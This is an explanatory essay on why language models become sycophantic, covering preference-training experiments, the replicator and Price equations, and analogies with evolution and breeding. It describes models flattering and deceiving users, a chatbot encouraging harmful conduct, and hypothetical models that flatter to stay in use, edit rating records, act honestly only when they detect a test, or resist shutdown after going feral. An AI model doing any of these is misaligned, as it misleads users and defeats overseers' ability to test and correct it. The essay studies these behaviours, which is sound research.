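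Blank and colleagues trained 15 more versions of the student with different pairs of teachers. The log ratio of the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation among the students. But larger teachers were often more sycophantic, so the students may have been learning some other trait of large models that makes them give in to users. A cleaner comparison would use two teachers of equal size and ability, one more sycophantic than the other.

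DPO on these pairs made OLMo 3 more sycophantic even though no rater had preferred a sycophantic reply, so preference training can increase sycophancy without raters approving of it. Fine-tuning on the chosen replies alone produced less than half of the increase.

Yang and colleagues tested the same DPO stage of OLMo 3 and found that sycophancy rose by only 3.3 points when users disputed answers about mathematics and medicine. But OLMo 3 was already giving way about 60% of the time on their test, which left less room for a rise. Both teams found that Tülu 3's sycophancy fell slightly after its original DPO stage, but it more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced that stage's data with replies from the Qwen models.

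### One explanation or several?

Vennemeyer and colleagues, whose work Ye and colleagues review, found that agreement and praise are separable inside a model. The two could therefore have different causes, but a single reward could also strengthen both. Evidence about when each appears is more useful. The table combines results from Yao, Yang and Blank and their colleagues.

| Kind of sycophancy | When it appears in open models | What later training does |
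|---|---|---|
| Deference to a claim made before the question | Already present in the base models | Increases the user's influence in some families |
| Dropping an answer after an objection | Mostly after fine-tuning on example answers, though some tests find it earlier | DPO increases it in OLMo and slightly reduces it in Tülu 3 |
| Validation of the user's feelings | Rises sharply with fine-tuning on example answers | Preference training changes it little |
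| Acceptance of the user's framing | Already common in base models | Little change in most families |

No single cause easily explains all four rows. Raters' approval can't directly explain base models' behavior, and imitation of web text doesn't explain why models become so much more validating after fine-tuning. Uncertainty explains even less, because a user's belief about when a bridge opened is evidence about the bridge, but their pride in a poem is only weak evidence that the poem is good. None of these tests measured how praise changed during training, so its origin is harder to judge.

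Reinforcement learning also affects the kinds of sycophancy differently. Sharma and colleagues found that a 52-billion-parameter model increasingly adapted its answers and feedback to the user's views during this training, while its repetition of users' mistakes showed no clear trend. In Claude 2, this repetition had increased. The effect of approval on even one kind of sycophancy can therefore vary with the model and its rewards.

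The kinds of sycophancy may still share some internal mechanisms. Yang and colleagues found their pattern of internal activity using multiple-choice questions about politics, philosophy and AI research. When they artificially strengthened it, two models also became more sycophantic in open-ended replies to users with misguided beliefs. On a 100-point scale, sycophancy scores rose from 23 to about 50 in SmolLM3 and from about 22 to 42 in Tülu 3, but hardly changed in OLMo 3.

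### How causes combine

These causes can act together with approval. In the account by Shapira and colleagues, preference training changes the frequency of replies that the model already gives, so the model can learn to agree through imitation, and approval can then make agreement more common.

In the earlier example about muscle and fat, the base policy agreed with the user's mistake 20% of the time, and training raised this to 40%. Suppose the model would have made the mistake only 1% of the time without the user's hint, and that imitation and deference account for the rest of the 20%. Removing the approval would then lower the final rate by 20 points. Removing the imitation and deference instead would lower it by about 37 points, because the same approval would raise 1% only to 2.7%. These reductions add up to more than 40 points because each cause multiplies the effect of the other, so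 it makes little sense to ask what share of sycophancy is due to approval.

Pretraining may make a model generally prone to giving way under pressure, but later training largely determines on which questions it does so. Two models with the same base can give way about equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai used the responses of related models to predict on which questions pressure would shift the finished Tülu 3 8B's responses. They started with each related model's responses without pressure, then added its reaction to pressure on each question. Adding these reactions removed 85% of the remaining error when the related model was Tülu 3's own version from the preference-training stage, but only 19% when it was a different model built on the same base.

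An experiment could separate these influences by training four versions of one base model. Two would learn from example answers that often agree with mistaken users, and two from equally warm answers that correct them. One version in each pair would then get rewards that favour agreement, and the other would get neutral rewards. If the two versions rewarded for agreement became equally sycophantic, those rewards would be enough to cause sycophancy by themselves. If the one trained on corrective examples stayed honest, a developer could prevent much of the problem by changing the examples, even without changing what raters like.

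## How selection in training differs from biological and cultural evolution

Natural selection can spread a trait only if some organism already has it. Similarly, preference training can directly reward a reply only if the model already gives it. Because of parallels like this, people describe training as a kind of evolution. The analogy is mathematically exact for the idealised reinforcement learning that Shapira and colleagues analyse, but much looser for real training. The differences affect who has to benefit from a behaviour before it can spread.

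### The same equation

The reweighting formula gives the probability of a reply *y* after training with optimisation pressure β. Suppose that the pressure rises gradually from zero instead of acting all at once. The logarithm of the formula is

$$\ln \pi_\beta(y)=\ln \pi_{\text{base}}(y)+\beta r(y)-\ln Z$$

To find how fast the probability changes, differentiate with respect to β. The base policy stays fixed, so its term disappears. The second term becomes *r*(*y*), and the derivative of ln *Z* is the average reward at the current pressure, r̄. Multiplying both sides by the reply's current probability gives

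$$\frac{d\pi_\beta(y)}{d\beta}=\pi_\beta(y)\left[r(y)-\bar r\right]$$

Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to model types of organism that reproduce at different rates. Here, reward takes the place of the rate of reproduction, and β that of time. A reply's share grows if its reward is above average and shrinks if its reward is below average.

In the example about muscle and fat, the base policy agrees with the user's mistake 20% of the time. Agreement earns a reward of 1 and correction earns 0.5, so the average reward is 0.6. Agreement earns 0.4 more than the average, so its share initially grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or eight percentage points, per unit of β.

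Adding up these changes over all the replies gives the rate of change for a behaviour that many of them share:

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}E[A]=\operatorname{Cov}(A,r)$$

As before, *A* is 1 for a reply that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't. The covariance equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference in average reward, so it starts at 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08. Shapira and colleagues use this starting rate to estimate the effect of weak pressure.

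If agreement grew at a constant 8 points per unit of pressure, a pressure of 2 would raise it by 16 points, to 36%. The formula gives about 40% because *p*(1 − *p*) rises from 0.16 to 0.24 as agreement goes from 20% to 40%, which increases the growth rate to about 12 points per unit by the end.

The covariance also appears in the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it as

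$$\Delta\bar\theta=\operatorname{Cov}(w,\theta)+E(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

where θ is the trait and *w* is a type's new share divided by its old one. The first term is the effect of some types becoming more common. The second is the effect of changes in the types themselves, for example when offspring differ from their parents. A reply that agrees with the user still agrees after reweighting, so the second term is zero here. At β = 2, agreement's share becomes 2.02 times as large and correction's 0.74 times. The covariance is 0.16 × (2.02 − 0.74), or the same 20 points as before.

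We can learn less about training from the exact match than it may seem. Frank describes the Price equation as a notation for change and fits natural selection, several training algorithms and Bayesian updating into one scheme. A historian who revises the probabilities of several dates for a bridge's opening reweights them in the same way, but few people would say the dates were evolving. We have to look at how training produces change to find out whether it resembles evolution in other respects.

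### One set of parameters, many replies

The formula can raise the probability of one reply to one question without changing the probabilities for any other question. But a language model computes all of its probabilities from the same parameters, so an update after one reply can also change the probabilities of thousands of others.

Suppose a very simple model has one parameter, which controls how readily it agrees with users who mistakenly say that muscle turns into fat or that Nice is the capital of France. The model agrees 20% of the time in both cases. Agreeing earns 0.5 more reward than correcting the user on the muscle question, but 0.1 less on the capital question.

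If training could treat the questions separately, a pressure of 2 would raise agreement about muscle to 40% and lower agreement about the capital to about 17%. But when a single parameter controls agreement on both, the muscle question pushes it up with a force of 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08, while the capital question pushes it down with a force of 0.016. Agreement therefore rises on both questions, even though the reward on the capital question favours correction.

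Real models have billions of parameters and can learn to treat different questions, or even different users, quite differently, so researchers have to measure in each case how far agreement spreads from one question to another. Shared parameters may help explain how training on pairs of replies with almost no visible sycophancy made OLMo 3 more sycophantic.

Similarly, in biology, one gene can affect several traits. But a population contains many different sets of genes at once, whereas this kind of training normally works on one current set of parameters. Frank shows how the same mathematics can describe both. The average trait in a population changes according to how performance varies with the trait and how much the individuals differ. As the individuals become more alike, the calculation becomes an update to a single set of parameters along the slope of performance at that point.

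The training algorithm estimates which way to change each parameter to raise the reward, then changes them all together. In biological evolution, mutations don't tend to occur where they would be useful.

Chance still plays a part in reinforcement learning, because only replies the model actually writes can be scored. If it agrees once in 10,000 replies and training samples 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of them agrees. Training would then not reward agreement directly, though agreement could still increase as a side effect of rewards for something else.

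Replies also don't reproduce. A high-scoring reply may never occur again in the same words, but the training update makes it and similar replies more likely. Best-of-N selection doesn't, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Its effects accumulate only if the developer then trains the model on the selected replies.

Finally, developers decide what earns a high score, and nothing about the model's own survival or welfare has to enter the calculation.

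### Imitating fixed examples

The selection described so far depends on the model's own replies having consequences. In pretraining and in fine-tuning on example answers, the model learns to imitate existing text, and no one scores replies of its own. If that text includes replies that agree with mistaken users, the model becomes more likely to agree too, even though no one has rewarded it for agreeing.

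The two kinds of training can also lead to different frequencies of a behaviour. Imitation tends to match the frequency in the examples, while reward tends to push it to an extreme unless something limits it. Suppose that 30% of the example answers agree with users' mistakes. Enough training on them will tend to bring a model's rate of agreement to 30%, whether it starts at 20% or 60%. A reward that favours agreement would raise the rate from either starting point, and stronger pressure would take it closer to 100%.

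Selection may still have occurred earlier, when the example answers were chosen. If a developer keeps only the answers that reviewers like and the model learns to imitate them, approval is part of the explanation for the model's behavior, even though the reviewers were approving answers written by someone else.

Direct preference optimisation on a fixed set of pairs is an intermediate case, because the model being trained may have written neither reply in a pair, as happened with OLMo 3. This is a little like a child learning by watching which of two siblings gets praised.

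### Which kind of evolution is it most like?

Besides natural selection, training can be compared to animal learning, the breeding of dogs and crops, and the spread of customs. These all involve variation and selection, but they differ in who benefits.

| Process | What varies | What is retained | What selects | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Inherited traits | Genes, through reproduction | Differences in survival and reproduction | Usually the organism or its relatives |
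| Learning by reinforcement | One individual's behaviour | Changes in the nervous system | Rewarding and painful consequences | Usually the learner |
| Breeding | Inherited traits | Genes of the plants and animals that people let reproduce | People's choices, planned or unplanned | Usually the people |
| Cultural evolution | Ideas, customs and products | Memories, records and imitations | What people adopt, and which groups or firms last | Individuals, groups, firms or nobody |
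| Reinforcement learning of an assistant | Replies the model samples | Changes in its parameters | The reward that developers set up | Possibly users or developers, but not necessarily anyone |

In an example from the philosopher Justin Garson, zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Striped zebras left more offspring than plain ones, so the stripes spread partly because they benefited the zebras. Agreement with users can spread in training without benefiting the model.

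Garson also doubts that this history explains why one particular zebra has stripes. That depends on the zebra's genes and development, and selection explains only why stripes are common among zebras. An assistant's training is different because it repeatedly changes the same model, so the model's own earlier scores help explain why it now flatters more than it used to.

In this respect, reinforcement learning is closer to its namesake in psychology. Garson describes an infant who learns to use a piercing cry because it brings its father more reliably than a softer one. Psychologists call this operant conditioning. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist most closely associated with it, titled one of his essays "Selection by Consequences".

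Unlike the infant, who gets its father's attention, a model gets only a number used to adjust its parameters. Animals mostly find food rewarding and injury painful because of their evolutionary past, so the behaviour they learn is usually good for them, with exceptions such as an addict who learns to pursue cocaine instead of food. In training, the developer determines how reward relates to welfare.

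Breeding is a better comparison for the developer's choices. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders pursue a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people favour some animals over others and change the breed without meaning to. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich discuss both ideas in relation to AI in *The Selfish Machine*. OpenAI's choice of the flattering GPT-4o update looks like unconscious selection, because managers knew that users liked it but apparently didn't know why. When the company later trained GPT-5 against sycophancy, that was closer to methodical selection.

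Darwin also observed that people "can act only on external and visible characters". A rater likewise sees a reply but not what the user will do with it. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders worked for centuries without understanding heredity, and that their crops sometimes went wrong. For example, new potato varieties have often turned out poisonous because a dormant gene became active again. Developers who select for friendliness can get sycophancy in much the same way.

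Cultural evolution is the best comparison for how models' habits spread between companies. An animal inherits its genes mainly from its parents, but a company can borrow an idea from any competitor. Models can also pick up habits from other models whose output appears in their training data. An opening such as "good question" could therefore spread through the industry without any company choosing it.

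Customs can spread because they work well. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa cite the sociologist Max Weber, who thought bureaucracies had spread because they were technically better than other forms of organisation. But Boudry and Friederich note that unreflective copying can also spread superstitions, addictions and fads, which harm the people who adopt them. If a sycophantic phrase spread by copying alone, its popularity would not show that it helped users or companies.

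### Can sycophancy have a function?

Philosophers disagree about whether something that never reproduces can get a proper function through selection. The traditional theory, which Ruth Millikan developed in detail, requires reproduction or copying. Garson (2016) argues in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that differential retention is enough, so a trait can get a function if what it did in the past made it last longer than its rivals.

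*Populations of Neurons and Rocks* (Roloff, 2023) recounts one of Garson's examples, in which an octopus meets a crab. A nerve cell that responds to crabs has two equally strong connections, one leading to attack and the other to retreat. The octopus attacks, the crab fights back, and the pain weakens the attack connection. Garson holds that the retreat connection now has the function of making the octopus retreat, even though that connection has never reproduced.

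Roloff reports in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Garson thinks behaviours selected by operant conditioning can acquire functions. Preference training looks similar to operant conditioning. A model can agree with a mistaken user or correct them, and the scores strengthen one tendency relative to the other. If Garson is right, there seems to be no reason to deny that a model's tendency to agree can have a function just because it doesn't reproduce.

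The usual objection is that this makes functions too easy to acquire. Soft rocks on a beach wear away faster than hard ones, so hardness helps rocks last, but nobody thinks hardness has a function. Garson first replied that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that scattered rocks don't affect one another in this way. His critics then gave the example of rocks in a tumbler, which meet this condition because they wear one another down.

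In response, Garson now requires that the members be of the same type and affect one another by using a common resource. Rocks in a tumbler use no common resource, but two animals at a small pool do, and one can drink water the other needs or help the other reach it.

A model's replies don't form a population in Garson's sense merely because their probabilities add up to one, so that one reply can become more likely only if others become less likely. The shares of hard and soft rocks on the beach also add up to one, and the rocks aren't a population. The opportunity to answer is a more promising candidate for a resource that replies compete for, since a model can't both accept and reject a claim in the same sentence, just as the octopus can't attack and retreat at once. But it's debatable whether that counts as using a resource.

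Some critics would go back to requiring reproduction. Garson replies that this also has strange consequences. He describes a machine that duplicates ball bearings when they fall into a gap. Smoother bearings fall in more often, so they multiply, yet it would be odd to say that their smoothness has a function.

Roloff also objects that Garson's theory doesn't say clearly where the population ends. The octopus's nerve connections compete for influence, but they also affect the octopus's rivals, its prey and the nerve cells inside those animals. Roloff adds that retention without reproduction can't make a trait spread. It can only remove the alternatives, and it preserves whole individuals with all their traits.

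This last objection applies better to some parts of AI development than to others. In reinforcement learning, agreement can rise from 20% of replies to 40% while other things about the model also change. Roloff considers the similar case of some crystals growing faster than others, and leaves open whether faster growth changes how common a trait is. The objection is stronger when a company keeps one finished model and deletes another, because the remaining model keeps its flattery along with its skill at coding.

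Roloff prefers to explain the octopus with Millikan's idea of a derived function. The brain has a mechanism whose function is to strengthen connections that lead to successful behaviour, and a connection that it strengthens takes its function from that mechanism. Applied to AI, this idea could lead to a different conclusion from Garson's. Developers build reward models to make assistants helpful, so if a tendency takes its function from that purpose, sycophancy is a malfunction. For Garson, a tendency's function is the effect that caused it to last. If agreement lasted because it scored well, then scoring well is its function, whatever the developers intended.

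Garson accepts that functions can conflict in this way. Whichever verdict is right, agreement could have become more common because earlier agreement scored well. If the experiments support this causal explanation, a dispute about the word "function" can't overturn it.

### Selection between releases

A company that trains several candidate models and releases one of them adds a second level of selection, which can favour different traits from the first. Among water striders, sexual aggression may help an individual male but harm his group, so selection between individuals favours it while selection between groups opposes it. Garson cites this case to show that functions can conflict under the traditional theory too. Flattery could likewise score well in training but lead the company to reject the models that flatter most.

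The second term of the Price equation makes it possible to add the two effects. Suppose a company starts with two models that agree with users' mistakes 20% and 30% of the time, an average of 25%. Further training raises each figure by 10 percentage points, to 30% and 40%. The company then keeps only the less sycophantic model.

| Source of the change | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between the models | The chosen model started at 20%, compared with an average of 25% | −5 points |
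| Training within the chosen model | It rose from 20% to 30% | +10 points |
| Total | From an average of 25% to 30% | +5 points |

Sycophancy rises even though the company chose the less sycophantic model. Someone who saw only the rise might conclude that the company preferred flattery, while someone who saw only the choice might think the company was solving the problem. To separate the effect of training from the effect of the company's choice, a researcher would need measurements of every candidate before and after training, which companies rarely publish.

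A new model may also share no parameters with the one it replaces. It can still inherit training data, reward models, tests and parts of the system prompt, any of which might make it sycophantic again. But engineers can change all of these at once in response to a single bad release. Natural selection can't plan a correction, and it usually works through many more generations than a company has releases.

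### Hendrycks's argument from competition

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will act on AI systems as companies compete, and that it will favour selfish ones. Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument as follows. The biologist Richard Lewontin named three conditions for natural selection: variation, differences in survival and reproduction, and inheritance. AI systems meet these conditions because they vary, some do better than others, and developers copy features from the successful ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, so advanced AI systems are likely to preserve themselves, gather resources and seek power over people.

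Boudry and Friederich accept that competing AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that dog breeding meets them too. Many breeds have become meek and obedient because people prevented aggressive dogs from reproducing. They argue that Hendrycks starts from a minimal definition of natural selection that includes breeding, but that his conclusion is plausible only for blind selection, in which nobody chooses what gets to reproduce.

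Boudry and Friederich treat selection as more or less Darwinian depending on several features, including how accurate the copying is, how gradual the changes are and how much passes between separate lines of descent. They consider the most important feature to be how far intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and people decide which systems to develop and release. Boudry and Friederich compare present systems to domesticated animals, but add that a domesticated system need not be safe, since some people breed dogs to be vicious.

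Competition could produce outcomes that nobody involved wants, since a careful company may lose customers to a careless one. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive markets. Passengers prefer safe airlines, regulators investigate crashes, and a failure can do a company serious financial harm. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy.

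Their reply shows convincingly that competition doesn't necessarily produce selfish machines, but it is less reassuring about sycophancy. A plane crash is obvious and unwanted, whereas flattery is pleasant, and a user may never find out that the advice was bad. The people doing the selecting can therefore favour flattery without noticing, or because they like it. The comparison with domestication even gives some reason to expect sycophancy, since selecting for docility and obedience could easily produce an assistant that agrees too much.

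Boudry and Friederich accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's argument. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money, selection could favour those that resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich call this going feral, as when domestic animals escape and start choosing their own mates. People would then no longer set the criterion for selection, and pleasing them would help a system only where it still depended on them.

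An AI system could also want to preserve itself without any evolutionary history, because staying in operation is useful for almost any goal. *The Selfish Machine* sets this argument aside. Boudry returned to it in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), objecting that it makes contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are connected.

### Does a sycophantic model want approval?

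People probably like sweet food because their ancestors got useful energy from it and had more children as a result. But people usually don't eat sweet food in order to have more children. Selection can favour a behaviour because of an effect the individual doesn't care about or even know about. Evidence that training selected for sycophancy because it won approval therefore doesn't show that a sycophantic model wants approval.

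Suppose a model flatters users throughout training and scores well. The flattery might come from a set of habits, such as agreeing when a user sounds confident and praising any poem. Or the model might be aiming at a high score and have worked out that flattery earns one. It might also have an unrelated long-term aim, and flatter so that developers keep it in use until it can pursue that aim. If all of these lead to the same replies in training, they earn the same reward, so the reward can't favour one over another.

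A habit of praise, a desire for approval and a desire to stay in use would lead to different behaviour in new situations. If a user truthfully said they gave a thumbs up only to harsh criticism, a model with a habit of praise might go on praising, but a model that wanted approval and believed the user would start to criticise. The model that wanted approval would also have a reason, which a mere habit doesn't provide, to edit the record of its ratings if it could. A model that flattered only to stay in use might stop once nobody could replace it.

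Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa describe two signs of goal-directed behaviour that can be observed without looking inside a mind: persistence, the tendency to correct course after a disturbance, and plasticity, the ability to reach the same result by different means and from different starting points. These signs would be evidence that a model has a goal of winning approval only if they appeared in the model's own behaviour. In the booking experiment by Williams and colleagues, filtering the training data led the model to replace its lies with another tactic, but only through further training. Training reached high ratings by another route, which resembles plasticity, but the model itself may not have had approval as a goal.

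The same team's therapy chatbot encouraged harmful conduct mainly in the few users who would reward it. A model that pursued approval as a goal would do this, but so would one that had learned a rule such as "encourage users who seem dependent." Researchers could test which explanation is right by telling the trained model that a dependent-seeming user will rate encouragement badly, and seeing whether it changes its advice without more training.

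Small open models can be primed to move towards an answer that the prompt merely lists. This is some evidence for simpler causes, since the shift makes little sense as an attempt to please the user. Larger models that reason before they answer may be different, because they are better at working out what a user or grader wants.

Almost any selected trait can be described as a strategy. Boudry and Friederich joke that the genes of cocker spaniels cleverly manipulate breeders by making puppies irresistibly cute. This description adds nothing, even if it isn't strictly false as a metaphor, because people's fondness for floppy ears already explains the breed. Saying that a model manipulates raters into rewarding it can be just as empty. The claim has substance only if the model represents the raters and chooses its replies by predicting what they will do.

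Selection during training may also not be the last influence on a model's motives. People acquire many of their ambitions from their culture and from thinking about their lives. A model that keeps memories between conversations, exchanges messages with other models or reasons at length about its aims might likewise acquire aims that training did not select for.

The distinction matters to a developer trying to remove sycophancy. If flattery is a set of habits, training on honest replies to many kinds of user may gradually replace them. If the model pursues approval, it could reply honestly wherever it detects signs of a test for flattery and continue to flatter elsewhere. A low score on the test would not distinguish the two cases, so the developer would also need to test the model without such signs.
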